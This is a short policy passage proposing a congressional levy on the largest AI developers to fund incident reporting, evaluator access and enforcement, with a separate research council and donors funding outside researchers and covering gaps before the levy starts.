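Several of these arrangements can work together. Congress could require developers to report incidents and give evaluators access, and pay for enforcement with a levy of about 0.3% of revenue on the largest developers. At present revenues, the levy would raise around $350 million a year from Anthropic and OpenAI. A separate research council could allocate the part of the levy meant for outside researchers, so that the regulator wouldn't be paying its own critics. Donors could fund the unusual ideas that a public agency would turn down.

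The law should set the levy's starting date, because British ministers left a similar power unused for nearly two decades. Donors could cover the years before the levy starts, and they should keep paying for at least a year afterwards. British charities had 13 days to adjust, and a research group that lost its staff during a gap in funding might need years to replace them.
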